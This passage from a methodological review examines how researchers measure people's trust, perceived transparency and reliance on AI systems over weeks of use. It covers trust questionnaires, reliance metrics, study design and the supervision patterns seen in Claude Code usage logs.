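In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) compared expected and experienced accuracy under two levels of transparency. Their E-meter rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by giving each of 600 words a weight and adding up the weights of those that appear. One version showed only a meter for the whole text, while the more transparent one also coloured each word to show how the program had interpreted it.

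The analysis covered 74 people recruited online. Before using either version, they watched animations of both, with Latin filler text, and predicted how accurate each would be for them. They predicted slightly higher accuracy for the version with coloured words, with an average rating of 4.57 against 4.24. They then used each version to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Afterwards, they rated the two about equally for accuracy and trustworthiness, and split evenly, 37 to 37, on which they would prefer to use again.

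The preference for more transparency therefore disappeared after a single use of each version. Thirteen people complained that the coloured words were distracting, but a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. The colours also exposed mistakes. One participant could not overlook that the program treated "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant.

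Some participants also thought the plain meter had abilities it lacked. Of those who preferred it, 24% said it took the context of their writing into account, but both versions ran the same program, which ignored context. A prediction test would have exposed this belief quickly. The E-meter would give "I was happy, not sad" and "I was sad, not happy" the same score because they contain the same words, but someone who thinks it considers context would predict different scores. Springer and Whittaker gave no such test, and only about nine people expressed the belief, so the experiment can't show how common the error was.

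Their follow-up interviews with 12 students suggest that learning about a system can make it feel less clear. Some were puzzled that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research has linked frequent use of the word to low mood. One student had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words. When the colours didn't fit the overall score, the student was confused at first and then worked out that some words counted for more than others. In a long study, a rating taken while the student was confused would have been lower than earlier ones, even though the student's understanding was improving.

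### Trust that rises or recovers without a test

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long experiment in which 171 people used a learning assistant that recommended how to study a text, for example as bullet points or as a graphic. About half the participants could open a short description of how the system produced its recommendations. About half of all participants received a faulty fourth recommendation. If they also had access to explanations, the assistant told them that one of its algorithms had been inaccurate.

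These are average trust scores from *Trust Development and Explainability* for the days around the fault:

| Group | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault, explanation | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanation | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault on day 4, explanation | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, no explanation | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

After the fault, trust fell by about 10 points in the group with explanations and by about 9 in the group without. A day later, it had recovered fully in the group with explanations but only partly in the other. The 5-point difference between the two groups on day 5 could be due to chance.

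If the recovery is real, the explanation might have helped people recognise when the fault would return, so that they could safely trust the other recommendations, or it might only have reassured them. Zafari and colleagues used questionnaires, interviews and focus groups, which can't distinguish between these possibilities. A prediction test couldn't have done so in this experiment either, because the researchers simulated the personalised recommendations and there was no real pattern of failures to learn.

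Zafari and colleagues also report a trend for people to find the system more trustworthy when an explanation was available, even if they didn't open it. The evidence for this is weak. By day 3 all four groups had received only correct recommendations, and combining the groups gives an average of 86.4 for people with explanations and 85.8 for those without. If the trend is real, it would be a clear case of reassurance without understanding, since people can't learn how a system works from an explanation they haven't read. A longer study should log who opens an explanation and compare those who never do with people who weren't offered one.

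Emotions may matter more as the novelty of explanations wears off. In *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Bernardo and Seva had 103 people use an image classifier with explanations for three days. They measured how useful people found it, their emotions, their trust and their reliance, and estimated how strongly each predicted the others. The links from usefulness to trust and reliance weakened over that time, while the effect of emotions stayed the same.

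Bernardo and Seva conclude that designers of systems for longer use should prioritize the emotional effects of explanations to get the most benefit from them. That advice makes sense for getting people to accept a system, but the same result is worrying if the aim is calibration, because a pleasant explanation can keep trust high even if users learn nothing from it about the system's mistakes. A less worrying possibility is that the link weakened because people made up their minds about the classifier on the first day and had little reason to change them. The study also leaves open whether people felt they understood the classifier better, because usefulness isn't the same as transparency.

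Trust also rose over three days in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people watched driving videos every morning and evening as if they were passengers in an automated vehicle. Coloured overlays marked the road users and signs that a computer vision model had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the model predicted they would cross. The model sometimes labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian or put the wrong icon above someone. Participants had mixed reactions to these inconsistencies, but their trust and sense of safety still increased.

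It is unclear whether they should have increased. Jansen and colleagues set out to measure trust, perceived safety, workload, preference, situation awareness, acceptance and perceived capability. None of these measures shows whether participants had learned when the model would misread a pedestrian. To find out, the researchers could have paused the video before an icon appeared and asked participants whether the icon would be correct.

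The videos may also have misled participants about how much an automated vehicle's mistakes matter. The researchers laid the model's output over recordings of real drives, so a wrong icon never changed what the car did. After six sessions in which visible mistakes had no consequences, a viewer could reasonably conclude that such mistakes were harmless, although they might not be in a car that acted on the model's output.

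Trust doesn't always rise with exposure or understanding. Jansen and colleagues cite a simulator study in which trust in automated driving stayed stable over five consecutive days. They also cite an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in which explaining why an automated vehicle acted as it did made people better at tasks such as predicting its actions but did not directly increase their trust. Researchers who measured only trust in that experiment would have missed this improvement.

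### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested whether warning people about a model's weaknesses improves calibration. In a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published in advance, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Participants saw each image with the model's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

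Before starting, one group of participants saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's prediction. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers then measured how far these ratings were from six benchmarks, such as the model's accuracy in the cases each participant saw.

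The warning had a limited effect. Participants who learned about the limitations differed from those who saw no examples in the calibration of their trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks, and in the calibration of their accuracy estimates on four. The groups also differed on a general trust questionnaire, but this difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics, such as their general tendency to trust AI. The three ratings of each case were so closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93) that participants may not have distinguished between them.

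The set of 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, about 31% versus 3% for trust in individual predictions. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the model's performance. That inference is weak because the benchmark also differed between sets. People who gave every prediction the same rating would have been close to the benchmark for some sets and far from it for others. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

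Self-rated understanding hardly changed during the half-hour study, averaging 5.65 out of 7 after the introduction and 5.62 after the 15 cases. Before judging any cases, people already felt that they understood the system well. They never learned which predictions were correct, so they had little chance of discovering that they were wrong.

The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but this doesn't show that it stayed the same. They couldn't get reliable results from the models they had planned for tracking calibration from case to case. Their public data may still allow a simpler test of understanding. If participants gave lower accuracy estimates to wrong predictions than to correct ones, they could recognize some failures, whatever their average estimate was.

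### Understanding that goes out of date

Employees who work with a system for years can learn its weaknesses in a way that a three-day study can't reproduce. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) is an interview study of logistics experts, some of whom had used an AI planning system since its introduction. They could clearly identify its flaws but had still come to trust it. We would hope to see the same in people who score well on tests of understanding, but an interview can't show whether these experts would have predicted the system's failures.

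Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the growth of trust and made it harder for the experts to control and understand the system. An improvement can thus raise trustworthiness while lowering tested understanding, because users' knowledge of where the old version failed no longer applies. If a user still rates transparency highly after an update, the rating may reflect the old version. Researchers should repeat the prediction test soon after each update, even if the next wave is weeks away.

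The experts also overrode some of the system's correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. A researcher who scored only whether the plan was correct would count this as under-reliance, even though an expert who rejects an efficient plan because it would exhaust a driver may understand the system very well. Prediction tests and questions about perceived accuracy therefore both need a definition of failure that users share.

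### When transparency ratings are informative

Transparency ratings used alone can measure little more than satisfaction. Mohseni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gedikli and colleagues (2014) in which people rated ten types of explanation, and their ratings of satisfaction and transparency were strongly related. People may prefer explanations that make a system clear, but liking a system may also lead them to rate it as more transparent.

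Placebo explanations can help separate perceived transparency from real understanding. Mohseni and colleagues cite a proposal by Eiband and colleagues to compare real explanations with ones that contain no useful information, such as saying that the system chose a result because it fitted best. If perceived transparency rises as much with the empty explanation as with the real one, the rating measures reassurance. If only the real explanation improves scores on the prediction test, people have learned something from it, even if both groups are equally pleased.

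Researchers can use transparency ratings to detect miscalibration when they can compare them with the same people's scores on tests of understanding over several waves. Ratings that rise while scores stay flat suggest that users are becoming overconfident about which outputs they can leave unchecked. If ratings fall while scores rise, users may only have discovered that the system is more complicated than they thought, and designers who respond by hiding the details could undo that gain in understanding.

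If researchers have time for only one of the two measures, they should keep the prediction test. Together with a record of which outputs people check, it can show which mistakes they are likely to miss, whereas people can rate a system as highly transparent and still miss all of its mistakes.

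## Combining trust questionnaires with records of behaviour

A long-term study needs both behaviour logs and trust questionnaires, though both can mislead. If a log shows that a driver took 95 of the last 100 routes her navigation app suggested, researchers still can't tell whether she thought the routes were good or was just in a hurry. A questionnaire can show that she trusts the app, but researchers can't learn from it whether she looks at a map before setting off.

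### The most common trust questionnaire

The most common trust questionnaire in AI research is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as confidence in the system, and five express distrust, such as wariness of it. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, and treated them as two ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into a single score.

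Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the US two short videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed. These were the average ratings:

| Video | Trust (1–7) | Distrust (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
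| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The scale clearly separates good performance from bad. But trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70, and a model that treated them as a single factor fitted the answers poorly. A two-factor model fitted better, although one measure of misfit was still 0.103, above the researchers' target of less than 0.06. They recommend reporting trust and distrust as separate scores.

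A single score can hide a large change over a long study. Suppose a driver who knows little about her app gives all 12 statements a rating of 2 in week 1. By week 8 she has learned to trust it on motorways and distrust it on farm tracks, so she rates the trust statements 5 and the distrust statements 6. Her single score rises only from 3.67 to 3.75.

The answers may split into two factors only because of the wording, since people sometimes misread negative statements or respond to them differently. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that distrust correlated more strongly with negative feelings (0.46) than with positive ones (−0.17). This is weak evidence against a wording effect, because people who readily agree with negative statements would produce the same pattern. Reporting two scores is still safer, because anyone who prefers one score can combine them later.

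Neither score alone can show over-trust or under-trust. Trust in the chatbot that made no mistakes averaged just 4.57 out of 7, but people had seen it answer only simple questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant.

The choice of questionnaire also affects what a study measures. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that their experiments and measures often left out elements of trust, such as participants having something to lose, so some of the studies may have measured something other than trust.

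### Scales with several parts, and a cut-off for over-trust

Madsen and Gregor's scale, also from 2000, divides trust into five parts: how reliable, technically competent and understandable people find the system, how much faith they have in it, and how attached they are to it. These parts can change independently over weeks of use, so researchers should report each one separately. For example, a driver may grow attached to a navigation app because it holds all her saved places, which would raise her total score even if her opinion of its routes stayed the same.

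The Human-Computer Trust Scale has nine statements, rated from 1 to 5. They cover competence (two statements), risk (two, which researchers reverse), benevolence (three) and legal and technical protection (two). The average is the trust score. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, propose a guideline for interpreting it:

| Score | Interpretation |
| --- | --- |
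| 2.30 or lower | Under-trust |
| 2.31 to 3.60 | Adequate |
| 3.61 or higher | Over-trust |

The scale's cut-offs label people as over-trusting or under-trusting without accounting for how good the system is, so a person who completely trusts an almost perfect system would get the same label as one who completely trusts a useless system. To set the cut-offs, Beltrão and colleagues showed 711 people short videos about facial recognition in policing and 227 people short videos about its use in payments. Participants completed the scale and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers merged these into four groups and derived the cut-offs from the groups' average scores. They had decided beforehand that complete trust suggests over-trust and that very low trust suggests under-trust.

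The average can also hide the belief that matters most. Suppose a driver strongly agrees that her app is competent (5 and 5), agrees that using it is risky (4 and 4, reverse-scored as 2 and 2), is neutral about its benevolence (3, 3 and 3) and doubts that the law protects her (2 and 2). Her score is 27/9 = 3.0, which is "adequate" even if the app gets half its routes wrong.

The cut-off doesn't separate individuals well either. In the policing study, the 181 people in the most trusting group averaged 3.68, with a standard error of 0.04. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.54, so if their scores were roughly normally distributed, about 44% of them fell below the over-trust cut-off. This is because Beltrão and colleagues based the cut-off on the confidence interval for a group's average, which is much narrower than the spread of individual scores.

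Beltrão and colleagues describe the ranges as a starting point and warn against overinterpreting them. A high score is a reason to compare a user's beliefs with the system's record, and to do that, researchers must also ask users how accurate they think the system is.

### Asking the same questions for weeks

Giving the 12-statement scale every day for eight weeks would require 672 answers from each participant. A more practical plan is to ask two or three questions a day and give the full scale at the start, middle and end. The daily short form should include at least one statement about distrust. Scharowski and colleagues warn that single questions and home-made questionnaires usually lack proper validation, so researchers should check that each participant's short-form scores rise and fall with their full-scale scores. They should also keep the wording identical throughout.

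Tired participants may stop reading the questions. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told people which answer to choose, and a long study can do the same at every wave to see whether more people fail them over time. Tired participants may also give every statement the same rating. On Jian and colleagues' scale, someone who does this by choosing 5 throughout looks like a user who trusts some functions and distrusts others. Response times can help to tell the two apart.

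People may also change how they use the scale. In week 1, a driver may rate her trust 5 because the app is better than she feared. By week 8 she has tried two other apps, and a 5 now means it is better than those. To detect this, researchers can also ask her at each wave to rate a fixed description, such as "an app that gets 80 of 100 routes right". If her rating of her own app rises from 4.5 to 5.2 while her rating of the description rises from 4.4 to 5.0, most of the increase in her app's rating probably reflects a change in how she uses the numbers.

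Finally, asking about trust may change it. A driver who rates her app every evening may start noticing its mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving a random half of the participants the daily questions and the other half only the first and last questionnaires. If the two halves differ in their final ratings or their logs, the daily questions have had an effect. Without that comparison, the findings of a long study might apply only to people who are regularly asked about their trust.

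### Four kinds of behaviour

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) uses "reliance" to cover both following and overriding an AI's recommendations. Both describe the user's final decision, so a long study should also record how the user reached it, by logging whether they checked the output and whether they monitored the system as it worked.

| Behaviour | Meaning | Example | How a record can mislead |
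| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | The final decision matches the advice | The driver takes the app's route | She would have taken that route anyway |
| Override | The final decision differs from the advice | She takes another route | She wants to stop at a bakery |
| Checking | The user looks for evidence about an output before using it | She compares the route with a map | The log shows an open map that she never looked at |
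| Monitoring | The user watches the system at work, ready to step in | She looks out for closed roads as she drives | Her eyes are on the road but her mind is elsewhere |

In the month-long driving trials, cameras recorded drivers' inattention, which is a measure of how closely they monitored the system. For AI assistants, researchers can measure checking by logging when people open a cited source, run a test on generated code or search for a second opinion. A log of one app will miss checks made elsewhere, so researchers should also ask people about those.

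Checking may be related to trust in ways that a count of accepted answers would not show. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who made more use of the AI's explanations said they were more willing to rely on it, while those who used the underlying evidence said they were less willing. This may be because wary people look for evidence or because seeing the evidence makes people wary. Repeated measurements could help show which comes first.

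### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement is the easiest behaviour to log and the hardest to interpret. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, see an AI's advice on each, and then give a final answer. The AI is right on 80 questions. Each person's first answers are right on 70:

| First answer | Advice | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 60 |
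| Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

Ana and Ben each agree with the AI from the start on 70 of the 100 questions, and we'll assume they keep those answers. On the other 30, each switches to the AI's answer 18 times, so both end up agreeing with the AI on 88 questions.

But Ana and Ben switch on different questions. Ana switches on 16 of the 20 questions where the AI is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong. Ben switches on 10 of the 20 where it is right and 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Ana ends with 84 correct answers, more than she or the AI would get alone. Ben ends with 72, and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

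The switching rate, a common improvement on agreement, is the number of times a user switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. Campagner et al. (2026) give formulas for this and other measures. The switching rate excludes the 70 questions on which the advice made no difference, but it is 18/30 = 60% for both Ana and Ben, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

For numerical advice, researchers can divide how far a person moves towards the advice by the gap between her first answer and the advice. If the driver expects a trip to take 40 minutes, the app estimates 60 and she settles on 50, she has moved halfway. This measure also doesn't account for whether the advice is right.

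### Two measures of good reliance

To separate Ana from Ben, researchers need to know the first answer, the advice and the correct answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combine these in two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

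| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 16/20 = 80% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Ben | 10/20 = 50% | 2/10 = 20% |

A person with low relative AI reliance often rejects advice that would have helped, while one with low relative self-reliance often abandons a right answer after wrong advice. Studies by other researchers have used these formulas, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), in which lay people chose between diagnoses of a cold, influenza and dengue with an AI's help.

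The two figures have to be read together. Someone who switches on a random 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 30% and a relative self-reliance of about 70%. The 70% reflects how rarely they switch, not good judgement. For anyone who switches at random, the two figures add up to about 100%, whatever the switching rate. Ana's total of 160% shows that she can tell good advice from bad, while Ben's total of 70% is worse than chance.

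Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Total | 101.5% | 108.3% |
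| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the 71.9% that people without explanations were good at resisting wrong advice. But that group's total is almost exactly what random switching would produce, so they may just have been reluctant to change their minds. The researchers also argue that the highlighted words did more than make people follow advice more often, because relative self-reliance didn't fall significantly. But that test was imprecise, and its result is compatible with a fall of about 10 points. The 7-point rise in the total could easily be due to chance.

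A single score of appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the interface. Yet people overrode about as much wrong advice with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people more compliant will tend to raise such a score. For example, if an AI is right in 75% of trials and people follow its right and wrong advice alike 4 percentage points more often, the score rises by 3 points from the right advice and falls by 1 from the wrong advice, a net gain of 2.

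### Using the measures outside the laboratory

Schemmer and colleagues' measures require people to answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used such a two-step procedure, but few people work this way in everyday life. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may change behaviour, citing research in which people over-relied less when they first did the task alone.

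A long study can limit this effect by asking for a first answer in a random tenth of cases, but few of those cases will count towards either measure. If an app is right 95% of the time, the driver is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, only about 10 cases in 100 combine a wrong first answer with right advice, and about 5 combine a right first answer with wrong advice. A driver who uses the app 300 times and answers first in 30 of them will provide about three cases for the first measure and one for the second. Researchers will have to pool data from many participants or use planted errors.

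Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead predicting people's first answers from data on how others answered without help. This does not disrupt the user's routine, but it works only if researchers have such data for similar cases and can predict individual answers reasonably well.

The measures also score decisions with hindsight, so even an ideal user can have low relative self-reliance if the AI's mistakes are impossible to spot. Researchers can learn more by comparing the same person's scores over time on similar cases, or by comparing her with the ideal decision-maker described by Guo and colleagues.

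### How closely trust ratings match behaviour

Trust ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings on a scale of trust and willingness to rely correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation.

Schemmer and colleagues found that people with higher trust were more likely to correct their mistakes after right advice, but also more likely to abandon right answers after wrong advice. Trust seems to have made them more willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong, which suggests that trust ratings capture this willingness.

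Measurement error also weakens the relationship between trust ratings and behaviour. With 16 reviews per person, each participant's score on either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures is based on only about four cases. A longer record would give a fairer test of how well trust ratings predict what someone does.

### What Claude Code's usage records show

Companies that run AI systems have far longer records than most researchers can collect. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, which can edit files and run commands. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approval, which let it proceed without asking, and could interrupt it while it worked.

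Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where Claude Code stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, stepping in when needed.

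That may be correct, but the same records fit several other explanations, including growing over-trust. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, and experienced users interrupt 90 turns. If 45 of those interruptions hit a turn with a serious mistake, the users are monitoring well. If only 9 do, they are doing no better than if they interrupted at random. The log shows a 9% interruption rate in both cases.

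People interrupt Claude for different reasons, according to Anthropic's list. They were providing missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and reacting to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive in 17%. In others, they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Many interruptions are therefore weak evidence of whether users notice mistakes.

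The rise in interruptions could also come from users switching to auto-approval. A user who approves every step can stop Claude Code by refusing permission, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. If this fully explained the rise and both modes had the same number of turns per session, users would have to interrupt about 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of other turns to produce the reported figures. That gap is large, but Anthropic could easily check for it by reporting interruptions separately for each mode.

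Experienced users may also give Claude Code different work, and Anthropic notes that harder tasks would need more human input. Its later report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. These changes make the explanation plausible but don't establish it, because they are over calendar time rather than each person's experience. Turns may also get longer as tasks grow, which gives users more time to interrupt each one.

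The rise in auto-approval could occur even if no user changed their behaviour, because users who auto-approve may be more likely to keep using the tool. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40%. The users who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual, since they had averaged about five a day. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the analysis on 18 February 2026.

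### Approving without checking

A log of permissions granted by hand may also exaggerate how much checking new users do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and suggests that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that they do, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

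Planting an error gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing manual approval. Unless the command appeared at a random time, testers who had already seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

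Even so, the result suggests that users who switch to auto-approval may give up less real oversight than one would infer from the log. They may still review other things carefully, such as plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions.

A change in default settings has since made the log harder to interpret. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check blocks risky actions and lets others proceed without asking the user. A study that ran through that summer could therefore record a jump in unapproved actions even if nobody's trust had changed. Researchers need to log default settings as well as software versions, and to distinguish settings that users chose from defaults they never changed.

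### Data that would separate the explanations

| Main cause | What further data would show |
| --- | --- |
| Growing over-trust | Users expect fewer mistakes than independent graders find, and the gap grows with experience. |
| Better calibration | Users' estimates move closer to the graders' results, and more of their interruptions hit real mistakes. |
| Changed tasks | Auto-approval and interruptions hardly change with experience on tasks of the same kind and difficulty. |
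| Selective survival | Individual users hardly change, but those who auto-approve from the start are more likely to stay. |

Several of these causes could operate at once. Anthropic could use its existing records to test for changed tasks and selective survival by following the same people and comparing similar work. To distinguish over-trust from better calibration, researchers would also have to grade a random sample of the work and ask the users, before they see the grades, how many serious mistakes they expect in it.

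## Planning the sessions, the errors and the length of the study

Company logs leave out much of what a study of trust needs, such as users' expectations and a grade for each output. Researchers who run their own study can collect these, but only if they settle the design before the first session. For example, asking a driver two months after she starts using an app won't reveal what she expected of it beforehand.

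### Field or laboratory

In a field study, people use the system for their own purposes, so they meet everyday cases and its mistakes have real consequences for them. But researchers don't control when the system fails, and they often don't know the right answer. In a laboratory, they can decide when it fails and use tasks with known answers, but a session lasting an afternoon is too short for habits to form.

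Repeated online sessions are a compromise. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search a housing website in three sessions, two days apart. Each search listed 12 houses, and participants earned 25 pence for finding the only one that met all the requirements. They could ask a recommendation system for help or look through the houses themselves.

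Because asking for help was optional, the researchers learned that 26 people never asked. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) instead told participants to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Compulsory use gives every participant a similar amount of experience, but it can't show who would have stopped using the chatbot. Researchers studying under-trust should therefore leave use optional.

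For most systems, researchers can combine both settings by planting an error in a short controlled session after weeks of ordinary use. The doctoral thesis *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* uses a similar range of settings, including laboratory experiments, a planning task spread over two weeks and interviews with long-term users. It concludes that trust and reliance are related but develop differently over time.

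### Counting uses and failures as well as weeks

As the Volvo trials showed, people can get very different amounts of practice in the same number of weeks. They also see different numbers of failures. If a navigation app gets 90% of routes right, a driver who makes ten trips a week will see about eight bad routes in eight weeks, while one who makes two a week will see one or two.

Calendar time matters too, because trust can change between uses. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people rated their trust before and after each of five drives. Average trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell slightly between them. The system failed during the fifth drive, and trust fell. Over the same period, someone who drives every day has more of these rises and shorter gaps between them than someone who drives once a fortnight.

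Researchers should store four numbers with every trust rating: how often the person has used the system, how many failures they have met, how long ago they last used it, and how long ago they last saw it fail. The simulator experiment *How Can I Trust You?* asked about trust eight times per drive and set the timing partly by how long ago the last failure had ended.

Researchers can send questionnaires after a set number of uses, with a fixed date as a fallback for people who don't reach that number. Without the fallback, they would hear least from the people who use the system least, who may be the ones who under-trust it.

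### Asking often at first and less often later

A single failure changes a new user's estimate of a system's accuracy more than an experienced user's. Suppose a driver's estimate of a navigation app's accuracy always equals the accuracy she has experienced. If her first bad route comes on trip 5, her estimate drops from 100% to 80%. If it comes on trip 20, her estimate drops to 95%, and on trip 80, to about 99%. Asking for her estimate after trips 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 captures most of the change with five questionnaires, whereas asking every five trips would take 16.

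Behaviour in the housing study also changed fastest at the start. In the group whose recommendations were always right, 35% of the people who opened the recommendation in their first search submitted it, and 63% did in the second search a few minutes later. The figure was 61% and then 65% in the second session, and 84% and then 89% in the third. About half of the total rise came between the first two searches, but researchers who stopped after two sessions would have missed most of the rest.

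Asking fewer questions later in the study also helps keep the answers thoughtful. De Jong warns that people who repeatedly see the same prompt may learn to respond without thinking. He is writing about prompts that encourage users to reflect on AI advice, but the same could easily happen with a trust questionnaire. Researchers should return to frequent questions only around events that could change trust, such as an update, a planted error or a break.

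Researchers should also ask about trust either always before use or always after it. If they ask before a drive in week 1 and after a drive in week 8, part of any increase in trust may come from the week 8 drive itself.

### What a gap without use reveals

In *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured trust before, during and after simulator drives, and again four months later. Trust rose during the drives and later fell, but at four months it was still higher than before the experiment.

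A rating taken straight after use therefore combines a lasting change in trust with one that fades. Suppose trust averages 4.0 before the first drive, 5.0 straight after the last one and 4.6 four months later. Only 0.6 of the 1.0-point rise has lasted, so researchers who stopped measuring on the day of the last drive would have overstated the lasting change by two thirds.

The drop doesn't show that drivers became better calibrated. If their trust matched the system's abilities at the end of the drives, it was too low four months later. Forgetting is one possible cause, but drivers may also have read about accidents or tried other cars in the meantime. Researchers who include a gap should ask people what they have heard about the system and whether they have used a similar one.

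### Choosing a comparison group

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot. One had no information about the user, one had summaries of earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a survey the user had filled in beforehand. Participants rated the chatbot's competence higher with each session, by about 0.14 points a day, and the increase was about the same for all three versions. If the researchers had tested only the personalised versions, they could have mistaken the increase for an effect of personalisation.

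Everyone in the study used a chatbot and answered the same questions every day, so the study can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of being asked about it. It also can't show whether the higher ratings were deserved, because most questions about relationships have no agreed correct answer.

A comparison group should differ from the others in one respect only. In the study's first session, people with the memory-based chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than people with the plain chatbot, although the memory-based one had no earlier conversations to draw on yet. The researchers suggest that the instructions they gave the personalised chatbots may have caused the difference.

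Researchers can study the effect of experience by staggering the start. A random half of the participants get the system straight away, and the other half get it several weeks later but answer the same questions from the beginning. If the system's maker is in the news in week 4, both halves hear about it but only one has used the system, so comparing their answers helps separate the effect of use from the effect of the news.

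### Keeping the same people

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The number of respondents went from 21 to 36 to 23 because some people left and others joined. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 respondents (52.4%) in the first wave to 22 of 23 (95.7%) in the third.

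This could have happened without anyone changing their habits. Suppose nine of the ten people who didn't use AI daily left after the first wave, and eleven new people who already used it daily joined. The third wave would then have 22 daily users and one other. Many people probably did start using AI more, but the percentages can't show how many.

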